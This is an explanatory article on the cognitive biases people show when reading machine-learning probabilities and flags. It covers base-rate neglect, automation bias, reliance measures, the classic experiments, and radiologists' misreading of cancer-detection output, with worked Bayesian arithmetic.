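# Cognitive Biases in Reading Machine-Learning Probabilities

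## What a model's probability means and how a correct reading works

Cognitive biases in reading machine-learning probabilities are systematic errors people make when they use a statistical model's number or warning to form their own judgement. A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Hospitals show radiologists a model's estimate of whether an X-ray contains signs of disease, lenders use models to estimate whether a borrower will default, and people can enter their symptoms into a screening tool on their phones. A person usually makes the final decision, so a good model helps only as far as that person reads its output correctly.

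Readers of a model's probability may forget how rare a condition is (base-rate neglect), stay too close to a number they saw earlier (anchoring), or use the model's output in place of checks they could have made (automation bias). They may also give a good model too little weight (automation neglect). These are errors only in comparison with a correct answer, and the usual standard for that answer is Bayes' rule, the theorem that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The *Bayesian benchmark* is the probability the rule gives when applied to everything the reader knows. A reader who follows a good model closely because the benchmark requires it is not biased, even if they look deferential.

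### Probabilities, flags and scores

A model's simplest output is a probability for one case, such as a 63% chance that this patient has pneumonia. Readers can take that number at face value only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the cases given 70%, for example, about 70% should turn out positive. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes, because a single patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. The cases must also come from the population where people use the model, because calibration depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is in that population. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which may later overdiagnose dengue among people who mostly have colds and flu. A model can also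 be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it gives every patient the base rate, its probabilities match observed frequencies but add nothing to what the doctor already knew.

A flag is a yes-or-no output that nearly always comes from comparing a score with a threshold somebody chose. The reader sees only which side of the threshold the case fell on. Two figures describe how well a flag works. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a flag from the same model can be strong evidence in one hospital and weak evidence in another that chose a different threshold.

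Many classifiers produce uncalibrated scores, which look like probabilities because they fall between 0 and 1. Cases that are more likely to be positive get higher scores, but the scores don't match the share of cases that are positive. Among cases scored 0.9, for example, 60% might be positive, or 99%. To read a score as a probability, the reader needs a record of how often past cases with that score turned out positive. Without that record, she knows little more than how the cases rank.

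The *likelihood ratio* makes all these outputs comparable. It is how many times more probable an output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For a flag, it equals sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, because it occurs in 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy.

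### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and the rule then needs a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Prior" means before seeing the model's output and "posterior" means after it. Suppose a physician thinks, from a patient's history and symptoms, that the chance of pneumonia is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The model flags the patient, and among patients like this one a flag is four times as probable with pneumonia as without. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 12 to 7, and 12 out of 19 is 63%. If the absence of a flag is four times as probable without pneumonia as with it, the odds would have dropped to 3 to 28, or about 10%, had the model not flagged the patient.

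The answer depends on the prior as much as on the model, for the same reason that the share of flagged patients who are ill (the *positive predictive value*) changes with the base rate. It also depends on the threshold. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold until sensitivity reaches 95% and specificity falls to 50%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is now only 1.9, so the physician should arrive at a probability of 45%, even though the flag looks the same on her screen.

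Suppose the model gives a probability instead of a flag. It is calibrated in a clinic where 30% of patients have pneumonia, it outputs 63% for this patient, and the physician knows nothing beyond the base rate. She should then take 63% as the probability of pneumonia. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, call the update trivial when the signal is itself the correct posterior. Adjusting the 63% downward "because the base rate is only 30%" would be a mistake, since the model has already taken the base rate into account. The physician needs to multiply again only if she knows something the model doesn't. She can divide the model's odds (12 to 7) by the base-rate odds (3 to 7) to recover the likelihood ratio, which is again 4, and multiply her own prior odds by it. If the patient's history had already brought her to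 50%, she should end at 80%.

The user's information can overlap with the model's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studies radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray that the model has processed. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore the one that holds *given what the user has already seen*. Suppose the physician has noticed a shadow on the X-ray, her 30% already reflects it, and the model reacts to the same shadow. Among patients with such a shadow, the model might flag 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the right answer is 39%. A physician who still multiplies by 4 counts the shadow twice and ends at 63%, an error called correlation neglect.

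### Putting numbers on a biased reading

Knowing the correct answer, one can describe how a particular reader misses it. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested a claim by psychologists that people revising their beliefs ignore base rates, and restated the claim in terms of a more general model. The idea is to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, and then allow each part of the sum its own weight. For a reader of a machine-learning model this becomes:

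log posterior odds = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the model's output + *d* × log odds before seeing it

The weight *b* applies to the model's output, and the weight *d* applies to the user's prior information. The formula is Bayes' rule when *b* = *d* = 1 and the likelihood ratio covers only what the output adds. A weight below 1 treats information as weaker than it is, a weight above 1 treats it as stronger, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The formula gives the following results for the physician with a prior of 30% and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4:

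| *b* | *d* | Answer | Departure from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46% | Automation neglect: too little weight on the model |
| 1.5 | 1 | 77% | Automation bias, in the sense of too much weight on the model |
| 1 | 0.5 | 72% | Base-rate neglect, if the prior is a base rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | Too little weight on both, which pulls the answer toward 50% |

The row with *d* = 0.5 can describe two different errors. If the 30% is just the frequency of pneumonia in the clinic, the reader has neglected a base rate. If it comes from her own examination of the patient, she has given her own findings too little weight relative to the flag, which is much closer to automation bias. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because the base rate and her own findings go into the same term. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and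 automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. On that definition, a reader with *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5 shows automation bias even though she reads the flag perfectly. A reader with both weights at 0.5 shows neither, because she weighs the two sources correctly against each other, but her answer is still six points too low. To measure distance from the Bayesian benchmark, a researcher therefore has to compare each weight with 1 rather than with the other weight.

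The term "automation bias" also has an older, looser meaning, in which the user stops checking other information because an automated output is there. This behaviour might produce a large *b*. But a person could check everything diligently and still give the model too much weight, so a large *b* alone does not prove that anybody skipped a check.

Base-rate neglect can make an answer too low as well as too high, because a low *d* pulls the prior toward even odds from either side. With a prior of 70% and the same flag, the correct answer is 90%, but a reader with *d* = 0.5 says 86%. People associate the bias with false alarms about rare diseases only because the priors in those examples are low.

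An experimenter also can't tell from a single answer which weight is off. A physician who says 72% may have *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, or she may have *d* = 1 and a *b* of about 1.3. To tell these apart, the experimenter can give her a case with a prior of 50%. The log of even odds is zero, so *d* drops out. If she now gives the correct 80%, she had underweighted the prior, and if she says 86%, she overweights the flag. Estimating the weights therefore takes many cases with different priors and outputs, and some way of knowing what the user believed before seeing the output.

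### When user and model disagree

Most experiments on human use of AI collect yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, and count how often people follow the model. That count alone gives little information about how accurate people's final answers are. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

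Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a more detailed measure of reliance. The user answers alone, sees the model's advice, then answers again. When the first answer differs from the advice and one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes. A user whose first answer was wrong shows *correct reliance* on the model by switching to the correct advice, or *incorrect self-reliance* (under-reliance) by rejecting it. A user whose first answer was right shows *correct self-reliance* by keeping it, or *incorrect reliance* on the model (over-reliance) by switching to the wrong advice.

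Two rates then describe a person's behaviour. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which the user switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which the user keeps a right first answer after receiving wrong advice. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect no one to do so, because some of a model's errors are random and can't be detected.

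*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the model's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own. This definition excludes cases where the two agree from the start, because those cases can't show reliance. If a physician says "pneumonia", the model flags pneumonia and she says "pneumonia" again, her final answer would be the same whether she trusts the model completely or never looked at it. If she abandons her answer after the model confirms it, she isn't relying on the model, since she is following neither her first judgement nor the advice.

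The restriction applies to yes-or-no answers. When people give probabilities, cases where they agree with the model are also informative. A physician who is already 70% confident should become more confident when the model flags the case, and the size of the change reflects how much weight she gives the model. This is a good reason to ask people for probabilities where an experiment allows it.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the approach just described. Another ten used a more traditional method based only on the advice and the final answer. Under that method, a user who was wrong before the advice, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant, even though the advice may have had no effect. The remaining two used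 a scheme that sorts all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. One paper's over-reliance rate may therefore include a class of cases that another paper excludes, so comparing the two rates requires checking how each team counted.

### Bias, noise and bad luck

If the physician answers 46% when the benchmark is 63%, she may be biased, or she may have been careless on this one patient. A bias shifts answers in a consistent direction, while random error, or noise, scatters them on both sides of the benchmark. Four physicians who answer 50%, 60%, 66% and 75% are all wrong, but their answers average 63% on the log-odds scale, so as a group they show a lot of noise and no bias. Four who answer 44%, 45%, 47% and 48% nearly agree, but they are all too low, which suggests a shared bias. Averaging several people's judgements reduces noise but does not correct a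 bias they share.

Bad luck is harder to separate from bias, because the usual measures mix the two. The physician who reads the flag perfectly starts at 30%, so her first answer is "no pneumonia". The flag raises her estimate to 63% and she changes to "pneumonia", which is the right choice if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Among 100 flagged patients just like this one, 63 have pneumonia and 37 don't. Since the patients look identical to her, she switches every time, and the four-outcome count records 63 cases of correct reliance and 37 of over-reliance. Her relative self-reliance is zero. A colleague with *b* = 0.5 stops at 46%, says "no pneumonia" all 100 times and never over-relies, but he is right about only 37 patients, compared with her 63.

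This is why following a wrong output does not by itself show a bias. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual practice of judging reliance by whether the model's output was correct *outcome-graded* reliance, and objects to it with an example of two identical loan applications. The model gives both the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision on the same information counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper also imagines a person who is right 60% of the time working with a model that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for that person to defer to the model when unsure, even on the rare occasions when the model is wrong.

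Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy behind reliance rather than its outcome. They consider reliance appropriate if the model could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. That knowledge may be only the model's track record. It may also include features of the case, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure in snow because it tends to fail there. Or it may concern the type of output. Someone who knows that a model seldom raises false alarms can accept its positives and scrutinize only its negatives. This standard is harder to apply than counting outcomes, because an experimenter has to establish what people could reasonably have expected.

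The right decision also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a pneumonia is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the physician should treat whenever the odds are above 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. She would treat the patient at 30% even without a flag. Most people she treats at that level will turn out healthy, so an observer who sees only flags, treatments and outcomes could easily think she obeys the machine.

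A wrong decision does point to a bias when the evidence available at the time favored a different one. Suppose the physician's own examination had led her to estimate a 10% chance of pneumonia. The model's flag should then raise her estimate to about 31%, and if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, she should still say "no pneumonia". If she says "pneumonia" because the model flagged it, she has made a mistake, even if the patient turns out to have it.

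Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measurement by comparing people's actual scores with two ideal scores. The first is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same cases and recommendations. The second is the best score that decision-maker could reach while following the model exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying on the model too much or too little overall. The gap between the second ideal and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the model on the wrong cases. If people follow a 66.7%-accurate model two-thirds of the time and override it only where it is right, their loss is almost entirely of this second kind, and urging them to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not address it. Separating the two losses also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues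 found in earlier work. Teams of people and models often do worse than the model alone, which suggests that people use it too little. But when researchers count individual errors in the same experiments, they mostly find people accepting wrong advice, and report that people use it too much.

All of this assumes that participants could have found the right answer. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best response from what the researchers provided. Participants therefore need some information about the base rate, how the model's output relates to the truth, and how their answers will be scored. Researchers must also judge each choice by its expected value. In Hullman and colleagues' example, a participant who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad has not made an error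 just because the simulated day stays dry. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of those 39 met the requirement in at least one experimental condition.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was 86% accurate in general. When participants who saw no explanations first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, they switched to it only 29.59% of the time. The researchers interpreted this as severe under-reliance. But they had given participants no figures on the model's accuracy, and they had chosen the 16 reviews so that the advice was right on only 50% of them. People working alone were right on 55.5%. A participant who knew these two figures would have done slightly better by always ignoring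 the advice, unless something in a review revealed the model's error.

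## Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. It is most harmful when a model is used to detect something rare. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, using a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model flags 8 of the 10 people who have the disease and 99 (10%) of the 990 who don't. Only 8 of the 107 flagged people are ill, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%. Von Felten and colleagues give these same figures for mammograms and note that the answer often surprises physicians as well as patients.

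The flag in this example is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8, but it is still probably a false alarm because the base rate is only 1%. A reader who ignores the base rate completely starts from even odds, ends at 8 to 1, and estimates a probability of 89%. A reader who gives the base rate half its proper weight estimates 45%, so even partial neglect makes a probable false alarm seem almost as likely to be right as wrong.

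The same model gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Ill people flagged, per 1,000 screened | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Someone who always answers 89% is right in the last row. Neglecting the base rate causes no error when half of all cases have the condition, so a person can read flags correctly for years in one setting and then misread them badly in another.

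### The inverse fallacy

The *inverse fallacy* is a different mistake that often leads to a similar number. It is mistaking the chance of a flag given disease for the chance of disease given a flag. In the screening example, a reader who makes this mistake concludes that a flagged person has an 80% chance of being ill, because the model flags 80% of the people who are ill.

A reader who commits the inverse fallacy ignores the false-alarm rate as well as the base rate. If a worthless model flags 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, a reader who neglects only the base rate will put the chance that a flagged person is ill at 50%. That is wrong for a rare disease, but it reflects that the flag carries no information. A reader who commits the inverse fallacy will still put the chance at 80%.

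People who ignore the base rate can give the same answer as people who mistake a test's sensitivity for the probability that a positive result is correct. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the second error gives an answer of 80%. Ignoring the base rate means starting from even odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4, which also gives 80%. The taxicab problem, the best-known test of base-rate neglect, uses these figures, so its results can't show which error a person made.

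### The founding experiments

In a classic study from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short personality descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was careful and conservative and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

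Nobody knows how much more often such a description fits an engineer than a lawyer, but this likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out when one compares their odds. The odds in the group that heard "70 engineers" should be 5.44 times the odds in the group that heard "30 engineers", because 7/3 divided by 3/7 is 5.44. If the "30 engineers" group says 50%, the "70 engineers" group should say 84%. The actual averages were 50% for the "30 engineers" group and 55% for the "70 engineers" group.

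Participants knew how to use a base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man without describing him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when participants read a description of a man called Dick that was irrelevant to both professions, they ignored the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed base-rate neglect to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how likely a case is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. They tested this with a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable student. More than 95% of 114 psychology graduate students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students' average ranking of nine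 fields by likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's ranking of the fields by how similar Tom W. was to their typical students. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they expected predictions from the kind of personality test behind it to be right only about 23% of the time.

Resemblance can't fully explain base-rate neglect, because people also neglect base rates when a problem gives them no resemblance to judge by. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem, in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a hit-and-run accident says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Green and wrongly call another 17 Green, so the chance that the cab really was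 Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Across three studies with 147 people, the median and the most common answer were both 80%.

The witness works like a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity, so this result alone can't show which error people made. Another of Bar-Hillel's problems can distinguish the errors. In it, 80% of young adults are married, and the percentage of suicides is three times larger among single young adults than among married ones. People were asked how many of 100 suicides were single. The correct answer is 43, but the most common answer was 75, which would be right if the two groups were the same size. Those who answered 75 had ignored the group sizes. The inverse fallacy can't produce this answer, because the problem doesn't give the suicide rate among single people.

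Bar-Hillel thought people ignore base rates because the figures seem irrelevant. She argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and combine two pieces only if they rank about equally. Information about the specific case, or about something that could have caused the outcome, outranks what looks like statistics. She tested this by making the base rate look causal. In one problem, two motors run a pumping station, one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a fallible device points to the other. The arithmetic is the same as in the cab problem, but the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. Weakening the evidence about the specific case also helped. When the witness in the cab problem only remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have, the median was 48%.

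These repairs were unreliable, though. Across five stories with causal base rates, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and Bar-Hillel did not offer a theory of what makes information seem relevant. Still, her account gives a reason to expect people to neglect a disease's prevalence when they read a machine-learning flag, because the flag concerns this patient and the prevalence seems to concern other people.

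Physicians make the same error with medical tests. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys described a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, and asked 60 physicians and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. If the test catches every case, there are about 50 false positives for each true one, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right, and nearly half said 95%. Ignoring the base rate gives 95%, but so does subtracting 5 from 100, so here too it is unclear how people arrived at it. Harvard researchers later repeated the question word for word, and doctors again did badly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

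Outside such puzzles, a doctor may also be wrong about the base rate. The limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios* reports that Daniel Morgan and colleagues gave four clinical scenarios to 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants, who overestimated how likely disease was. An overestimate like this could come from neglecting a known base rate or from reasoning correctly with a wrong one.

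### Objections and replies

Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had oversold the bias. He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the other evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's data support part of this, since the small difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. It is therefore too strong to say that people generally ignore base rates, but the claim that they underweight them still holds, since 55% is far below 84%.

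Koehler also objected to using Bayes' rule as the standard. He argued that few real decisions fit the rule as neatly as textbook problems do, and that researchers often apply it without checking its assumptions or asking what people were trying to achieve. The cab problem, for example, assumes that Green and Blue cabs are equally likely to be in accidents. In the engineer problem, participants had to believe that the psychologists' descriptions were drawn at random, but Kahneman and Tversky had written Dick's to be uninformative. Participants who suspected this had less reason to rely on the 30% base rate.

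*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, agrees that the field needed a wider range of methods but defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian benchmark.

 

*Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) adds that a person is sometimes required to adopt the base rate as their own probability and sometimes only permitted to. Much depends on which group the base rate describes and how precise it is. A physician might have an exact figure for everyone who visits the hospital and only a rough one for elderly smokers, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which she should start from.

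Gigerenzer (1991) raises a more basic objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He argues that most of these supposed errors break no rule of probability. Many statisticians hold that probabilities are long-run frequencies, and on that view "the probability that this cab was Green" has no meaning, so no estimate of it can be wrong. He also showed that the distinction between single cases and frequencies matters to ordinary people. In two experiments, participants' average confidence in single answers to general-knowledge questions was about 15 percentage points higher than the share they got right. But when he and his colleagues asked the same people how many of the last 50 questions they had answered correctly, their estimates were within 4 points of the truth.

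That experiment concerned overconfidence, but the wording of a question can also create or remove apparent base-rate neglect. Teaching people with counts of patients instead of percentages relies on this effect. The philosophical objection has less force for someone reading a model's flags, because "What share of the people this model flags are ill?" is a question about frequencies. The answer is 8 out of 107 on any interpretation of probability.

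Newer experiments still find the bias. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 9,002 participants, in which people received accurate information about which groups the top performers came from. When the groups differed in size, this information could lead people to false beliefs about which group performed better. A large group supplies many top performers simply because it is large.

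### Whether feedback and experience correct it

Base-rate neglect might matter little in practice if people learned from their mistakes, since a radiologist eventually finds out about many of her false alarms. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether people do learn, using a version of the cab problem that avoids several of the older objections. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes. In each of 200 rounds, a computer drew one project at random and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time. Participants estimated the chance of success after a positive and after a negative result, with a payment that rewarded accuracy, and then learned whether the project had succeeded. The screen showed a record of all past results.

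In the first round, 56% of the 64 participants gave the answers that come from ignoring the base rate completely, and fewer than 5% gave the Bayesian answers. The average estimate after a positive test was 64%, when the correct answer was 41%. After 200 rounds it had fallen only to 54%, so participants on average still rated a project with a positive test as more likely to succeed than to fail.

A control group of another 64 people did the same task without knowing the base rate or the accuracy of the test. They could learn only from the outcomes, yet they finished at 46%, closer to the truth than people who had all the information needed to calculate it. The difference came from people in the informed group who had started by ignoring the base rate completely. Esponda and colleagues concluded that these participants had used the figures to reach a wrong answer they felt sure of, and so had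 little reason to study the outcomes.

Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told participants after the first round that their answer was wrong, without explaining why, final answers averaged 43%. When participants could lock in an answer and skip the remaining feedback, only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. A running table of how often projects had succeeded after each test result also helped, and answers averaged 44% with it. Most workplaces have no such table, and a doctor who sees outcomes one at a time, months apart and mixed in with other cases, has a harder task than the participants who failed to learn.

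On-the-job experience seems to reduce base-rate neglect somewhat. In *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025) compared medical professionals, who regularly deal with diagnostic tests, with people in other occupations. Medical workers with more years of experience were less likely to ignore the base rate completely, gave more accurate estimates and adjusted them more when the base rate changed. Experience made no such difference in other occupations, which suggests that exposure to tests matters, not just age. Because the study compared different people, those who stayed in medicine might have been better at this from the start. Araujo and colleagues considered this and other explanations and concluded that experience reduces the bias, though it was still common at every level of experience.

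### Radiologists and a cancer-detection system

Computer-aided detection (CAD) systems mark suspicious areas in medical images. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography used one, yet several studies had found that the systems did not make diagnoses more accurate. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether radiologists were misreading the output.

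Twenty-eight practicing radiologists, recruited at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America, each judged 20 hypothetical cases. Each case gave the base rate of breast cancer (0.5% or 5%) and the system's sensitivity (95% or 100%), false-alarm rate (5% to 95%) and verdict (positive or negative), but did not include a mammogram. The radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability of cancer, and their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high.

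Base-rate neglect was part of the problem, since a tenfold difference in the base rate had no statistically significant effect on the radiologists' estimates. But it can't explain all of the results. The clearest evidence comes from the negative verdicts. If a system that catches every cancer finds none in a case, the chance of cancer is zero. Someone who ignores the base rate would still arrive at zero, because the likelihood ratio is zero, which makes the odds zero whatever the base rate. The inverse fallacy also gives zero, because the chance of a negative verdict given cancer is zero. Yet the radiologists gave estimates above zero. Statistical comparisons across all the cases also showed that neither error fully accounted for the answers.

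Branch and colleagues also found that the radiologists wrongly ignored the false-alarm rate when the verdict was negative, though they took it into account when the verdict was positive. The mistake is understandable, because a negative verdict can't be a false alarm, but the same rate determines how many healthy women the system clears. If a system misses 5% of cancers and clears only 5% of healthy women, a negative verdict is equally likely for women with and without cancer, so it leaves the chance of cancer at the base rate.

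Some of the 30-point overestimate may be noise. The correct answer was never above 51%, and after a negative verdict it was never above 5%. When the correct answer is that close to zero, careless errors are almost always overestimates. The radiologists also had only a few minutes. In a clinic, they would have had the image and decided whether to recall the patient, without stating a probability.

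A second experiment addressed that last point with 25 people who had no medical training. They overestimated the chance of cancer by 37 points on average, and in separate trials they chose to recall 83% of patients with a positive verdict and 38% of those with a negative one. They often recalled patients whose chance of cancer was zero, which caution alone seems unlikely to explain. Their recall decisions also tracked their probability estimates, which suggests that the misreading would affect what people do. These experiments did not test whether this holds for radiologists.

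### Probabilities that already contain the base rate

A flag has to be combined with a base rate, but a calibrated probability already includes one. Bar-Hillel made this distinction long before modern machine learning. She wrote that if statistics show how often a condition is present when a cue appears, the base rate becomes immaterial once the cue has appeared. A calibrated probability provides this kind of information. The base rate remains crucial, however, if one knows only how often the condition produces the cue, which is what sensitivity measures.

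A reader who has learned to beware of base-rate neglect can overcorrect by applying the base rate to a probability that already includes it. For example, a model calibrated in a clinic where 5% of patients have a disease might give one patient a 30% chance of having it. A physician who multiplies the model's odds by the base-rate odds gets about 2%, and may send the patient home despite the 30% risk.

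The calculation changes when people use the model where the condition is more or less common. Developers often train models on data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which can make a rare condition easier to learn. Suppose a model is calibrated on such data, with a prevalence of 50%, and a clinic with a prevalence of 5% starts using it. The model gives a patient an 80% probability of having the condition.

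In the original data, 80 out of every 100 people with this output were ill and 20 were healthy. In the clinic, ill people are a tenth as common as before and healthy people are 1.9 times as common. The 80 become 8 and the 20 become 38. Eight out of 46 is 17%, which is the probability the physician should use. The general rule, known as a prevalence correction, is:

corrected odds = model's odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

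Here the model's odds are 4 to 1, the old base-rate odds are 1 to 1, and the new base-rate odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19. Kahneman and Tversky used the same arithmetic to compare their two groups. The likelihood ratio cancels, so the correction can be made without knowing it.

Correcting a model's output for a new clinic's base rate assumes that the clinic's ill patients resemble the ill patients in the original data, and that its healthy patients resemble the healthy ones. If the original patients came from a hospital ward and the new ones have milder disease, the model may respond differently to them, and changing the base rate won't fix that. The physician also needs to know which base rate the output already reflects. If the developers have adjusted the model for her clinic, correcting it again counts the base rate twice.

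### A symptom checker trained on too much dengue

Users of a symptom checker rarely know what population its training data came from. Von Felten and colleagues examined what happens when that population is wrong. They generated artificial patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, and trained two versions of a screening tool. One version learned from equal numbers of patients with each disease, while the other learned from data in which about 90% of patients had dengue and therefore diagnosed dengue too often.

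The 46 participants, all living in the United Kingdom and mostly without medical expertise, read that colds are the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They then diagnosed 60 patients with each tool, giving an answer before and after seeing its advice. The researchers picked the cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they took some account of its rarity. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, which von Felten and colleagues interpret as base-rate neglect. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced tool raised them by more than half. With the unbalanced tool, participants also became more likely to choose dengue as the trials went on, even before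 they saw the advice for a new patient. The researchers conclude that the tool's bias amplified the participants' own.

However, participants often rejected the unbalanced tool's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced tool. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced tool's bias toward dengue and began to dismiss its advice even when it was correct.

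It is harder to say how much of the shift toward dengue was base-rate neglect. The artificial patients came from a dataset with 100,000 cases of each disease, so dengue was far more common among them than the description of Europe implied. A participant who saw repeated dengue diagnoses might reasonably have concluded that these patients were unusual. Even the balanced tool was trained on a population in which a third of patients had dengue, so its outputs would need a large prevalence correction before use in Europe.

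Another difficulty is that the researchers inferred neglect from how often participants chose each disease. These counts don't show how probable a participant thought dengue was, so there is no Bayesian benchmark to compare them with. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring could explain some of the pattern. They also asked participants for probabilities from 0 to 100%, which would test for neglect more directly, but left those answers out of the paper.

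## Misreading the confidence figure itself

A physician who knows the base rate and uses a well-calibrated model can still misunderstand the percentage on her screen. She may round it to a yes or a no, or not realize that it describes a group of similar patients. She may decide after one unexpected outcome that the number was wrong, or misjudge how much a result should change her mind. If the model is a chatbot, she may see no number and guess its confidence from how the answer sounds.

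### Turning a probability into a yes or no

Someone who reads 63% as "pneumonia" and 30% as "no pneumonia" is rounding the probabilities to yes or no. This treats 51% the same as 99% and as the opposite of 49%. People eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision, but 50% is the wrong cutoff if one mistake is worse than the other. If missing a pneumonia is again five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, consider 100 patients with a 30% probability of pneumonia. Treating them all means 70 unnecessary treatments. Rounding 30% down to "no" means 30 missed cases, which do as much harm as 150 unnecessary treatments.

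Rounding a probability to a yes or no also makes later evidence harder to use. A physician who remembers only "no pneumonia" has no prior odds to update when the model flags the patient.

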